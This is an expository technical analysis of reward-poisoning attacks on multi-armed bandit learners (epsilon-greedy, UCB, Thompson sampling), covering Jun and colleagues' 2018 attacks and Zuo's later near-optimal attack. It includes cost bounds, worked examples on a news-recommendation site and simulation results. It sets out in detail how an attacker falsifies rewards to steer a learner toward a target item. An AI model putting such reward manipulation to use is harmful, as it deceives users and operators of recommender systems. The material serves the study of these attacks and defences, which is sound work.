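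With the standard schedule $\varepsilon_t=\min\{1,cK/t\}$, $S$ is at most $cK(\log T+1)$, so $\widetilde N$ is of order $\log T$. The noise term grows more slowly, because

$$N\beta(N)=\sigma\sqrt{2N\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}$$

increases only like $\sqrt N$, up to a logarithmic factor. Corollary 1 puts the two together. For fixed $K$ and $\delta$, the attack cost is

$$\widehat O\Bigl(\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i\,\log T+\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}\Bigr),$$

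where $\widehat O$ hides factors of $\log\log T$. An attacker who doesn't know the means can therefore guarantee success at a cost that adapts to the gaps, much as the oracle's does. No attack on this schedule can improve on the $\log T$, as *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* proves.

On the two-article news site with $c=1000$ and a million readers, this attack with $\delta=0.025$ would change rewards by a total of about 420, compared with about 720 for the oracle attacker and about 7,560 for the constant attacker. By the end of the run, its allowance shrinks to 0.008 per pull, while the oracle attacker always subtracts 0.05 on top of the gap. Theorem 1 gives a looser upper bound of about 770.

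### The simulations

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two arms whose rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The target arm's mean reward was 0, so the other arm's mean equaled the gap between the two. The learner explored with probability $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, and the attacker used $\delta=0.025$. They ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each.

The first set of runs fixed $\sigma$ at 0.1 and varied the gap. The average attack cost grew in proportion to $\log t$, more steeply for larger gaps, as Corollary 1 predicts.

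Next they fixed the gap at 1 and varied $\sigma$ to see whether the noise term fades. They plotted the logarithm of the cost against $\log\log t$, where growth like $\sqrt{\log t}$ has slope 1/2 and growth like $\log t$ has slope 1. All the curves eventually approached slope 1, but those with more noise took longer. The worked example suggests that this is because the first perturbation includes an allowance of $2\beta(1)$, which is about $6.7\sigma$ in this setting. If $\sigma$ were 1, the attacker would initially subtract about 7.7 for a gap of 1. It takes several more pulls to use up the excess, and this learner explores the other arm only about six times in 100,000 rounds, so a "large enough $T$" can be very large.

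In the last comparison, both the gap and $\sigma$ were 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Exploration alone accounts for about five pulls of each arm over that many rounds, so the attack could hardly have produced more target pulls.

The 6 is probably the count in a typical run rather than an average over many runs. This learner explored at a rate of $1/t$, but for a gap of 0.1, the logarithmic guarantee that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report requires a rate above $200/t$. A learner that explores so rarely will sometimes get stuck on the worse arm for a long time, even without an attacker.

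The simulated setting also falls just outside Theorem 1. With two arms and $\delta=0.025$ the theorem needs $S\ge 12.20$, and $\sum 1/t$ reaches only 12.09 after 100,000 rounds. Jun and colleagues note that slightly looser bounds would remove the condition. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, give one that has no such condition. They use Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of how rare each exploration pull is, to show that with probability at least $1-\delta'$ exploration pulls an arm at most

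$$\frac SK+\sqrt{2\,\frac SK\log\frac1{\delta'}}+\frac13\log\frac1{\delta'}$$

times under any schedule. With $\delta'=\delta/K$, this comes to 14.8 pulls for the simulated setting, and the theorem's own formula would have given 15.0. So the missed condition makes no practical difference.

### Other exploration schedules

Theorem 1 applies to any schedule with enough exploration, and both of its conclusions depend on $S$. Exploration pulls non-target arms about $\frac{K-1}{K}S$ times in total, and the attacker changes the reward by roughly the gap on each of these pulls. The table compares four schedules for two arms with a fixed positive gap. The row for $1/t^2$ uses the Bernstein bound because $S$ may be too small for the theorem.

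| $\varepsilon_t$ | Exploration rounds $S$ | Expected exploration pulls of the other arm in a million rounds | Growth of attack cost | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ | below 1.65 | fewer than 1 | bounded | yes |
| $1/t$ | about $\log T$ | 7 | $\log T$ | yes |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | about $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ | 7,500 | $T^{2/3}$ | yes |
| 0.33 | $0.33\,T$ | 165,000 | $T$ | no |

With $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$ the attack still succeeds, since $T^{2/3}/T$ goes to zero, but the attacker has to alter the rewards far more. In the worked example's problem, with a gap of 1, the attacker would have to subtract about 7,500 in total over a million rounds, compared with fewer than 20 under $1/t$. This extra exploration also hurts the learner when nobody attacks, because the learner explores the worse arm as often as it would under attack, so its regret is also at least of order $T^{2/3}$.

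At a constant exploration rate of 33%, the attack fails by definition because the target's share of the rounds never approaches one. On the news site, it would still raise the celebrity item from about 165,000 showings per million readers to about 835,000, or five readers in six, which may be all the attacker wants. The attacker would have to change the rewards by a total of about 9,700, by the same calculation that gave 420 for the decaying schedule.

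At the other extreme, a learner that stopped exploring after its first $K$ pulls would require the least reward manipulation. The attacker would perturb each non-target arm's reward at most once, during those pulls.

An attacker who can only add fake records before the learner starts faces the same limit. Zeng and colleagues attacked UCB with some fake records that made the target look better and others that made the other arms look worse. They extended this attack to epsilon-greedy, where it also needs $S$ to be $o(T)$ to succeed. In their simulations with ten arms and up to a million rounds, the learner chose the target in every exploitation round and pulled other arms only when exploring.

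When the target's true mean is near the bottom of the valid range, epsilon-greedy takes fewer fake records to attack than UCB, even though the attacker can't stop the exploration. Lifting the target's average by $\rho$ takes the same $T\rho/R$ or so fake top ratings against both learners, where $R$ is again the width of the range. The rivals make the difference. Against UCB, each of them needed on the order of $1/\rho^2$ fake bottom ratings to shrink its bonus. Epsilon-greedy has no bonus, so the fake bottom ratings only have to outweigh the genuine rewards that a rival collects during exploration, and if exploration pulls it at most $B$ times, about $RB/\rho$ of them are enough. The best choice of $\rho$ then divides the fake records equally between the target and its rivals, for a total of about

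$$2\sqrt{T(K-1)B}.$$

With $\varepsilon_t=\min\{1,cK/t\}$ this is of order $\sqrt{TK\log T}$, compared with $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ for UCB.

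## How does the attack on UCB work?

UCB returns to an arm with a low recorded average reward only when the arm's bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$, has grown enough to make up for that average, whereas epsilon-greedy explores at random. The attacker can therefore delay the return by lowering the average further, but can't prevent it forever, because the bonus eventually exceeds any fixed shortfall.

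The attack on epsilon-greedy would fail against this learner. That attack holds the other arm's post-attack mean $2\beta(N_K)$ below the target's, and the allowance shrinks about as fast as the target's own bonus. For large $t$ it is close to $4\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_K}$. If rewards had no noise, the learner would stop choosing the other arm only when

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}<(4+3)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_K}},\qquad\text{that is, when } N_i>\tfrac{9}{49}N_K.$$

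With two arms, the learner would still pull the non-target arm in roughly 15% of rounds however long it ran, and the attacker would have to alter the reward in nearly all of those rounds. For the target's share of pulls to approach 100%, the attacker needs a gap between the arms that doesn't shrink as the learner pulls the target more.

### The perturbation

Jun and colleagues supply that distance with a constant margin $\Delta_0>0$. Their attacker does nothing in the first $K$ rounds, when the learner tries each arm once in any order. After that, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker applies the smallest perturbation that achieves

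$$\hat\mu_i(t)\;\le\;\hat\mu_K(t-1)-2\beta(N_K(t-1))-\Delta_0,$$

where $\beta$ is the same confidence width as in the attack on epsilon-greedy. Solving for the perturbation gives

$$\alpha_t=\Bigl[N_i(t)\,\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\!\!\sum_{s<t:\,I_s=i}\!\!\alpha_s-N_i(t)\bigl(\hat\mu_K(t-1)-2\beta(N_K(t-1))-\Delta_0\bigr)\Bigr]_+.$$

The first term is the sum of all the arm's genuine rewards, including the new one. Subtracting the earlier perturbations gives the total the learner would record if the attacker left the new reward unchanged. The last term is the highest total that meets the condition. As before, the attacker never changes the target arm's rewards, and it needs to know $\sigma$ but not the arms' true means.

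Because the attacker does nothing in the first $K$ rounds, its first perturbation of an arm has to be larger. The learner has already recorded one genuine reward from that arm, so this single perturbation has to bring down the average of two rewards.

### How often the arm comes back

The proof bounds the number of non-target pulls by comparing a non-target arm's UCB score with the target's when the learner pulls the non-target arm again. Suppose again that every pre-attack mean stays within its confidence width and that $\delta\le 1/2$. Suppose also that the learner pulls non-target arm $i$ for at least the third time in round $t$, and that its previous pull was in round $t'$. Only the arm's first pull was in the first $K$ rounds, so the attacker was active in round $t'$ and left the arm's average at least $2\beta(N_K(t'))+\Delta_0$ below the target's.

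Since then the arm's average hasn't moved, while the target's may have dropped. The argument for epsilon-greedy showed that it can't drop by more than $2\beta(N_K(t'))$. So at round $t$ the arm still trails by at least $\Delta_0$, and for the learner to choose it anyway, its bonus must exceed the target's by at least that much:

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i(t-1)}}-3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_K(t-1)}}\;\ge\;\Delta_0.$$

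Dropping the target's bonus and solving for the pull count gives

$$N_i(t-1)<\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log t.$$

The pull in round $t$ adds one. An arm with at most two pulls is outside this argument, and adding 2 to the bound covers both cases:

$$N_i(T)\;\le\;2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T.$$

How often UCB returns to a non-target arm depends on the margin relative to the noise level, not on the gap $\Delta_i$, so it returns to an excellent arm no more often than to a mediocre one. The only difference is that the attacker has to reduce the reward more each time UCB pulls a better arm.

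This bound is a quarter of the one for the oracle attack, which was about $36\sigma^2\log T/\xi^2$ pulls for a distance of $\xi$. Under the oracle attack the other arm's recorded average still fluctuates, so the UCB proof has to allow for an error of one bonus in the average as well as the bonus itself. Here the attacker sets the average directly, so one bonus has to cover the whole distance instead of two, which divides the bound by four.

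### The cost bound and Theorem 2

As with epsilon-greedy, the individual perturbations drop out of the total. In any round $t$ in which the attacker perturbs arm $i$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{s\le t:\,I_s=i}\alpha_s&=N_i(t)\bigl(\Delta_0+2\beta(N_K(t))+\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\hat\mu_K(t)\bigr)\\
&\le N_i(t)\bigl(\Delta_i+\Delta_0+\beta(N_i(t))+3\beta(N_K(t))\bigr)\\
&\le N_i(t)\bigl(\Delta_i+\Delta_0+4\beta(N_i(t))\bigr).
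\end{aligned}$$

The last step replaces the target's confidence width with arm $i$'s wider one, which requires the target to have at least as many pulls as arm $i$. The comparison of scores also shows this, because when the learner returns to arm $i$, that arm's bonus is larger than the target's, so the learner must have pulled it less often. The final expression depends only on arm $i$'s pull count and never decreases, so it remains valid in the rounds between perturbations.

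The one exception is just after the first $K$ rounds, when the learner may have pulled arm $i$ twice and the target once. The proof by Jun and colleagues omits this case, but covering it adds at most $6(\beta(1)-\beta(2))$ per arm, which doesn't grow with $T$.

Their Theorem 2 sums these bounds over the non-target arms. Write $M=2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$ for the bound on pulls. If $T\ge 2K$ and $\delta\le 1/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner pulls the target at least

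$$T-(K-1)M$$

times, and the attack cost is at most

$$M\sum_{i<K}(\Delta_i+\Delta_0)+\sigma(K-1)\sqrt{32\,M\log\frac{\pi^2KM^2}{3\delta}}.$$

The square-root term is $4(K-1)M\beta(M)$ written out. The failure probability is $\delta$ instead of epsilon-greedy's $2\delta$ because UCB makes no random choices, so the guarantee can fail only if an average falls outside its confidence width. The widths hold for all pull counts simultaneously, so the attack is anytime for a fixed margin.

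### A worked example

This example reuses the noiseless rewards from the attack on epsilon-greedy, 0 from the target and 1 from the other arm. The attacker still allows for noise with $\sigma=0.1$, and now uses $\Delta_0=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The figures below come from the formulas.

The learner pulls each arm once in rounds 1 and 2, and the attacker leaves both rewards unchanged. In round 3 the bonuses are equal, so the learner pulls the better arm. The confidence width after one pull is 0.312, so the attacker must lower that arm's recorded average to $-0.625-0.1=-0.725$. The arm's two actual rewards of 1 total 2, but the recorded rewards can total at most $-1.450$, so the attacker subtracts 3.45 from the second reward and the learner records $-2.45$ instead of 1.

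After that, the learner pulls the target more than 128,000 times in a row. The other arm's bonus after two pulls is $0.3\sqrt{\log t/2}$, which does not exceed the sum of the 0.725 gap and the target's remaining bonus of 0.003 until about round 128,890.

| Pull of the other arm | Round | Perturbation | Recorded reward | Recorded mean afterwards | Total perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
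| 2nd | 3 | 3.450 | −2.450 | −0.725 | 3.45 |
| 3rd | about 128,890 | 0 | 1 | −0.150 | 3.45 |
| 4th | the next round | 0.967 | 0.033 | −0.104 | 4.42 |
| 5th to 93rd | the next 89 rounds | 1.104 each | −0.104 each | −0.104 | 103 |
| 94th to 143rd | spread out up to 10 million | about 1.10 each | about −0.10 each | about −0.10 | 157 |

When the arm returns, the target has so many pulls that $2\beta(N_K)$ has shrunk from 0.625 to 0.004. The attacker now only needs the arm's average to be at most $-0.104$. The average is still below that after a genuine reward of 1, so the attacker leaves the reward unchanged. But the arm has only three pulls, so its bonus is still 0.59, and the learner keeps choosing it while the attacker holds its average at $-0.104$. The bonus doesn't fall below the required 0.107 until the arm has 93 pulls. This burst lasts 91 rounds and accounts for nearly all of the attacker's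 total reward reductions up to that point, which sum to 103.

Over ten million rounds, Theorem 2 limits pulls of the other arm to 147 and the cost to 188. The calculated figures are 143 and 157, so the bounds are quite tight here.

The burst is a weakness of the attack. It happens because the attacker lets the arm's average rise just when the learner is about to test the arm again. If the attacker had kept the average at $-0.725$ on the third pull, it would have had to subtract 1.72 from that reward, but the learner would not have pulled the arm again until about round 40 million. The total over ten million rounds would then have been 5.2.

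### Choosing the margin

An attacker can also avoid the burst by choosing a larger $\Delta_0$ at the start. The next table repeats the calculation for several margins.

| Margin $\Delta_0$ | First perturbation | Round in which the arm returns | Pulls of the other arm in 10 million rounds | Total perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.35 | 29,400 | 560 | 588 |
| 0.1 | 3.45 | 128,900 | 143 | 157 |
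| 0.2 | 3.65 | 3.8 million | 36 | 43 |
| 0.23 | 3.71 | 11.4 million | 2 | 3.71 |
| 0.85 | 4.95 | about $10^{21}$ | 2 | 4.95 |

Raising the margin $\Delta_0$ from 0.1 to 0.23 makes the first perturbation only 0.26 larger but reduces the total perturbation over the whole run by more than 150. The return time is sensitive to the margin because it grows exponentially with the square of the distance, and the arm is pulled again when $\log t$ reaches about $2(0.625+\Delta_0)^2/(3\sigma)^2$. Within ten million rounds, raising the margin beyond 0.23 only makes the single perturbation larger, since the arm is already pulled just twice, the fewest pulls this attacker can work with.

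A real attacker couldn't rely on 0.23. With noiseless rewards, the allowance of 0.625 is unnecessary, so all of it helps keep UCB from choosing the other arm. With noisy rewards, an unusually high first reward from the target can use up much of the allowance, because the attacker sets the other arm's average relative to a target average that is about to fall. To keep UCB from choosing the other arm in every case that the confidence widths cover, the margin must be large enough without the allowance.

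If the attacker picks a margin proportional to $\sigma$, Theorem 2 gives a cost of

$$\widehat O\Bigl(\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i\log T+\sigma K\log T\Bigr).$$

For epsilon-greedy, the noise term was only of order $\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ because the attacker's allowance per pull shrank as data accumulated. Against UCB, the attacker applies the full margin on every non-target pull, and the number of those pulls grows like $\log T$.

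An attacker who knows $T$ can do much better by letting the margin depend on it. For large $T$, the part of Theorem 2's bound that depends on the margin is, for each arm, about

$$2\Delta_0+\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_0}.$$

The first term is the margin paid on the two pulls that no choice of $\Delta_0$ avoids, and the second is the margin paid on all the returns. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

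$$\Delta_0=3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{2}}.$$

This is also exactly the bonus that an arm with two pulls has in round $T$. With this margin, an arm that the learner has pulled twice can't come back before the run ends, so the attacker alters at most one reward per non-target arm. For the worked example it comes to 0.85, the last row of the table. The attack cost is then

$$\widehat O\bigl(K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}\bigr)$$

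for large $T$. The gaps still contribute up to $2\Delta_i$ per arm, but that contribution doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

This is less than the oracle attack requires with a fixed $\xi$. It also matches the oracle attack with $\xi$ tuned to $T$, up to slowly growing factors, even though the oracle attacker knows the true means.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* describes a simpler version for a known $T$. It assumes that the learner pulls the target first. The attacker then lowers the first reward of each other arm to below the target's by $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ plus a constant multiple of $\sigma$ for noise. An arm with one pull never has a bonus above $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ within the run, so with high probability the learner never pulls it again. The gap has to be larger than in the two-pull version, but the attacker only has to lower one reward instead of the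 average of two, so the leading term per arm drops from $4.24\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ to $3\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. With $2\beta(1)$ as the noise allowance, the worked example would need a total perturbation of 2.83 over ten million rounds instead of 4.95.

Guessing the horizon wrong does little harm. If the run goes on longer than the attacker planned, Theorem 2 still applies with the margin the attacker chose. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in $T$ raises the bound on pulls by about 21 with a margin of 0.1, and by about 0.3 with a margin of 0.85. An attacker who doesn't know when the learner will stop should therefore choose a large margin. But with any fixed margin, the bound on the cost eventually grows like $\log T$. Jun and colleagues left open whether an anytime attack could achieve $\sqrt{\log T}$, and *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* later gave one, which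 increases the push with every pull.

On the two-article news site, the attacker may need to change only one reward. Clicks have $\sigma=1/2$, and for a million readers the margin that keeps UCB from returning to an arm after two pulls is 3.94. With $\delta=0.025$ and no clicks yet on either article, the attacker has to lower the reward from the flood report's second showing by about 14.6. The celebrity item then gets all but two of the million showings. Attacking the epsilon-greedy learner on the same site required changes to rewards totaling about 420. But the attack on UCB leaves a record of about minus 15 clicks from one reader, which anyone who looked at the data would notice.

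If the attacker chose a margin equal to $\sigma$ instead, the flood report would get about 120 showings in a million, and the total perturbation would be about 66. The first perturbation would still be about 7.7, because $2\beta(1)$ alone is 3.3 and the attacker has to lower two rewards by that amount. A smaller margin therefore raises the total perturbation, and the first falsified record remains implausible.

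### The simulations

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on the same kind of two-arm problem as for epsilon-greedy, with $\delta=0.05$ and 100 trials of ten million rounds each. In one set of experiments, they fixed $\sigma$ at 0.1 and varied the margin, and the attack cost fell as the margin rose. In the other, they fixed the margin at 0.1 and varied $\sigma$. For large enough $t$, the cost grew almost in proportion to $\log t$, as Theorem 2 predicts for a fixed margin.

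In both groups they saw a large perturbation near the start and slow growth afterwards. They explain that the early perturbations lower the other arm's average so much that the target has the better UCB score for many rounds. The worked example has the same early perturbation but then a sudden jump at round 128,890. Averaging over noisy trials would smooth out such jumps because their timing depends heavily on the target's first reward. In the example, UCB returns to the other arm after about 8,000 rounds if that reward is one standard deviation above its mean, and after about 3.8 million if it is one standard deviation below.

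In the last experiment, the learner under attack pulled the target arm in all but 2 of the ten million rounds, compared with 156 target pulls in total without the attack. The learner first pulled the other arm in the opening rounds, when the attacker does nothing. So if the count describes a single run, the attacker altered at most one of the ten million rewards.

Jun and colleagues don't state the margin, gap or noise level for this experiment, but the pull counts give some indication of all three. Without an attack, UCB pulls the worse of two arms about $9\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_1^2$ times, where $\Delta_1$ is the gap. For ten million rounds this is about 145 when the gap equals $\sigma$. That is close to the 156 they report, so the gap probably equaled $\sigma$, as in their last experiment on epsilon-greedy. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a margin of 0.1, UCB would usually have returned to the other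 arm and pulled it well over 100 times. It pulled that arm only twice, which suggests a margin of at least about 0.23, unless the run was lucky.

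## What is the least an attacker must spend?

With a fixed margin, the total reward corruption needed to attack UCB eventually grows like $\log T$, and the 2018 attack reduces this to $\sqrt{\log T}$ only if the attacker knows $T$ in advance. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) shows that an anytime attack can do as well, up to factors of $\log\log T$, and that no attack on UCB can grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log T}$. The paper first appeared in 2020 as *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*. The 2024 version changes several constants and adds two defenses and an attack on a third algorithm, Thompson sampling.

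### A margin that grows with every pull

Zuo's attacker replaces the constant margin $\Delta_0$ with one that grows exponentially. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, including the first time, the attacker applies the smallest perturbation that brings the arm's post-attack mean down to

$$\hat\mu_K-2\beta(N_K)-3\sigma e^{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ counts the arm's pulls before the current one. The margin is therefore $3\sigma$ after the first pull, $3\sigma e$ after the second and $3\sigma e^2$ after the third.

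An attacker who doesn't know $T$ can't predict how large UCB's bonus will get. But when the learner returns to an arm, the bonus must have outgrown the current margin, so the attacker multiplies the margin by $e$. This limits how far the margin can exceed what the attacker needs.

To see how long an arm stays away, suppose the learner has pulled it $n$ times. Its margin is $3\sigma e^{n-1}$ and its bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$. The allowance $2\beta(N_K)$ covers any later fall in the target's average, so the learner can't return to the arm until

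$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}\ge 3\sigma e^{n-1},\qquad\text{that is, until}\qquad \log t\ge n\,e^{2(n-1)}.$$

After one pull the right-hand side is 1, which gives no protection beyond the allowance. After two pulls it is $2e^2\approx14.8$, so the learner can't pull the arm again before about round 2.6 million. After three it is $3e^4\approx163.8$, which delays the next pull until about round $e^{164}$, a 72-digit number. These times don't depend on the noise level $\sigma$, which cancels. The number of pulls grows only like $\frac12\log\log T$.

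The cost follows from the same inequality. The learner makes its $n$-th pull of an arm, for $n\ge2$, only if $e^{n-2}\le\sqrt{\log T}$, so the margin never exceeds $3e\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. The attacker's total on the arm is then at most

$$n\bigl(\Delta_i+4\beta(n)+3e\sigma\sqrt{\log T}\bigr).$$

Since $n$ is of order $\log\log T$, summing over the arms gives Zuo's Theorem 1: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the attack cost at every $T$ is

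$$\widehat O\Bigl(K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}+\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i\Bigr).$$

The attacker does pay the gap again on every pull, but $\widehat O$ hides that factor of $\log\log T$.

By Zuo's definition above, the margin after $n$ pulls is $3\sigma e^{n-1}$, but the proof uses $3\sigma e^{n}$. The growth rate is the same either way, but a single run can look quite different. The noiseless example from the attack on UCB has a gap of 1, $\sigma=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and ten million rounds. If the learner pulls the target first, then under the definition it pulls the other arm in round 2, around round 15,600 and around round 4 million, and the attacker subtracts 9.65 in total. About 6 of that comes from the last pull, when the margin rises to 2.2 although 0.7 would have been enough for the remaining rounds. With the proof's margin, the attacker subtracts 2.44 in round 2, and the learner does not pull the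 other arm again for about ten billion rounds.

The choice of $e$ isn't critical. The first version multiplied the margin by 1.1 instead, which in this example would give six pulls and a total of about 9.2.

### Why no attack on UCB can do better

For the lower bound, take two arms and suppose that the attack works. Consider the last round $t$ in which the learner pulls the target. The target's score must be the higher one in that round, and its bonus is close to zero because it has had nearly all the pulls. If the other arm has had $n$ pulls, its recorded average must therefore be at least $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$ below the target's. Its true mean is $\Delta$ above the target's. If every pre-attack mean equaled its true mean, the attacker would have had to spend at least

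$$n\Bigl(\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}\Bigr)=n\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{n\log t}.$$

The total change an attacker must make to the rewards increases with $n$, the number of pulls of the non-target arm that the attacker allows. It is therefore smallest, at about $\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, when the attacker allows only one. Raising the target arm's average reward by the same amount would require a much larger total change.

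Real averages miss their true means, and a miss can favor the attacker, so Zuo's theorem is weaker. It states that if $T$ is large enough and the attacker spends less than

$$\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}-1,$$

then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm more than $T/26$ times. This applies even to an attacker who knows $T$.

The proof contains a slip. When the target has had 25 times as many pulls as the other arm, its bonus is a fifth of the other arm's, so the two differ by $2.4\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$, not the $2.8\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$ that Zuo writes. The noise allowance can reach $2.58\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$, which is more than the corrected difference. The theorem still holds for large $T$, because if the other arm has around $T/26$ pulls, the attack cost $n\Delta$ is already of order $T$. If it has far fewer, the target's bonus is small enough for the argument to work.

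The theorem determines how fast the attack cost must grow, but its bound is a poor guide to the actual cost. For $\sigma=0.1$, ten million rounds and a gap of 1, it rules out only attacks that spend less than 0.09. If the gap is 0.1, the bound is negative until the number of rounds $T$ exceeds roughly $e^{1673}$. Most of the looseness comes from rounding in the proof. Keeping the exact confidence widths in the same argument raises the bound in the first example to about 1.9, and both bounds hold with probability 0.9.

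| For a gap of 1, $\sigma=0.1$, ten million rounds | Total perturbation |
|---|---|
| Zuo's lower bound | 0.09 |
| Same argument with exact confidence widths | 1.9 |
| Least possible if every average equals its mean | 2.20 |
| One altered reward, $T$ known | 2.83 |
| 2018 attack, margin tuned to a known $T$ | 4.95 |
| Zuo's anytime attack (as defined / as in the proof) | 9.65 / 2.44 |
| 2018 attack, margin 0.1 | 157 |

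### Epsilon-greedy needs order log T

With $\varepsilon_t=cK/t$, epsilon-greedy's exploration pulls every arm about $c\log T$ times regardless of what the attacker does. The attacker has to cancel the better arm's advantage each time exploration pulls that arm.

Zuo turns this into a bound for two arms by looking at the last exploitation round in which the learner pulled the target. If the target got at least three quarters of all pulls, that round falls in the second half of the run. By then, with high probability, exploration has given the other arm $n\ge\frac12c\log T$ pulls. The target must have had the higher recorded average, so the attacker has spent at least $n(\Delta-2\beta(n))$. Once $T$ is large enough for $\beta(n)$ to be below $\Delta/3$, this is more than

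$$\frac{n\Delta}{3}\ge\frac{c\,\Delta\log T}{6}.$$

An attacker who spends less than that leaves the better arm with more than $T/4$ pulls, with probability at least 0.8. In the 2018 attack on epsilon-greedy, the attacker spends order $\Delta\log T$ for large $T$, so the attack's growth rate can't be improved.

Here too the constants are of little practical use, because on the two-article news site with $c=1000$, $\beta(n)$ doesn't fall below a third of the gap until about round $e^{92}$. The reasoning behind the bound is still informative at a million readers. Exploration shows the flood report about 7,200 times, and canceling its advantage of 0.05 on each showing takes a total of 360. The 2018 attack would need about 420, which leaves little room for improvement.

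On the same site, the minimum for UCB, $\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, is under 6. But UCB can still require a larger total change to the rewards than epsilon-greedy. In the 2018 simulation with a gap and $\sigma$ of 0.1, epsilon-greedy under attack pulled the other arm only 6 times in 10,000 rounds. Canceling the gap on those pulls takes about 0.6, while UCB would require about 1.0. The growth rates show which learner requires less only when $T$ is large enough, and how large depends on $c$, the gap and the noise.

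### Thompson sampling

The first version of Zuo's paper suggested that UCB might be easier to exploit than randomized algorithms such as epsilon-greedy. The later version shows that randomness alone doesn't protect a learner. Thompson sampling is randomized, and an attacker can also control it by changing rewards by a total of only about $\sqrt{\log T}$.

In the form Zuo attacks, the learner draws a random number for each arm each round and pulls the arm with the largest draw. The draws for arm $i$ are normally distributed around the arm's recorded average, with variance $1/N_i$. An arm with few pulls has widely scattered draws, so it is sometimes pulled despite a low average. As it accumulates pulls, its draws cluster around the average. Exploration therefore depends on the recorded rewards, as it does in UCB, and an attacker can suppress it by lowering them.

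The attack has the same form as before. After each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker pushes its average below the target's by

$$2\beta(N_K)+4e^{N_i}+\sqrt{8\log\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}}.$$

The last two terms replace UCB's margin and have to cover the scatter of the draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no draw in any round $t$ misses its arm's recorded average by more than

$$\zeta(t)=\sqrt{2\log\frac{\pi^2Kt^2}{3\delta}}.$$

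For the non-target arm to win, its draw and the target's would have to close the whole distance between them, and together they can close at most $2\zeta(t)$. That is no more than $4\sqrt{\log t}$ plus the constant in the last term. The exponential term reaches $4\sqrt{\log t}$ after about $\frac12\log\log t$ pulls, and the arm then stays away until at least round $t$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the attack cost is

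$$\widehat O\Bigl(K\sqrt{\log T}+\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i+K(\sigma+1)\sqrt{\log\tfrac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}}\Bigr).$$

Here $\sqrt{\log T}$ isn't multiplied by $\sigma$, because this learner scatters its draws by the same amount however noisy the rewards are.

Under Zuo's lower bound for two arms, an attacker who spends at most $\Delta+0.1\sqrt{\log T}$ leaves the better arm with more than $T/10$ pulls, with probability 0.81, if $T$ is large enough. With that budget, the attacker can push the better arm's average at most $0.1\sqrt{\log T}$ standard deviations of its own draw below the target's. The better arm is therefore still pulled in each round with probability above $T^{-0.1}$, which adds up to at least $T^{0.8}$ pulls by the middle of the run. The perturbation then hardly affects the average because it is spread over so many genuine rewards, and in the second half the arm is pulled in each round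 with probability above 0.4. The printed proof ignores the noise in the genuine rewards. This shouldn't change the conclusion for large $T$, since after $T^{0.8}$ pulls the true gap is much larger than the error in the average.

### The experiments

Zuo simulated both attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards, using gaps and noise levels of 0.1, 1 and 2, and ran the 2018 attack on UCB for comparison. Each run lasted a million rounds. (The text reports 20 trials per setting and the table's caption 10.) The average attack costs for a gap of 1 were:

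| Noise level $\sigma$ | 2018 attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

The attack cost rises faster with noise for UCB than for Thompson sampling, as the theorems predict, and somewhere between noise levels of 1 and 2 it becomes lower for Thompson sampling. Under both of Zuo's attacks, the learner never pulled the non-target arm more than twice in a trial. For UCB, both ways of counting would guarantee this, because the learner could not pull that arm a third time before round 2.6 million.

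The UCB totals are consistent with the attacker altering a single reward, using the larger margin from the proof. At $\delta=0.05$, the reduction in the first reward, $1+2\beta(1)+3\sigma e$, is 2.4, 15.4 and 29.8 for the three noise levels, close to the figures Zuo reports.

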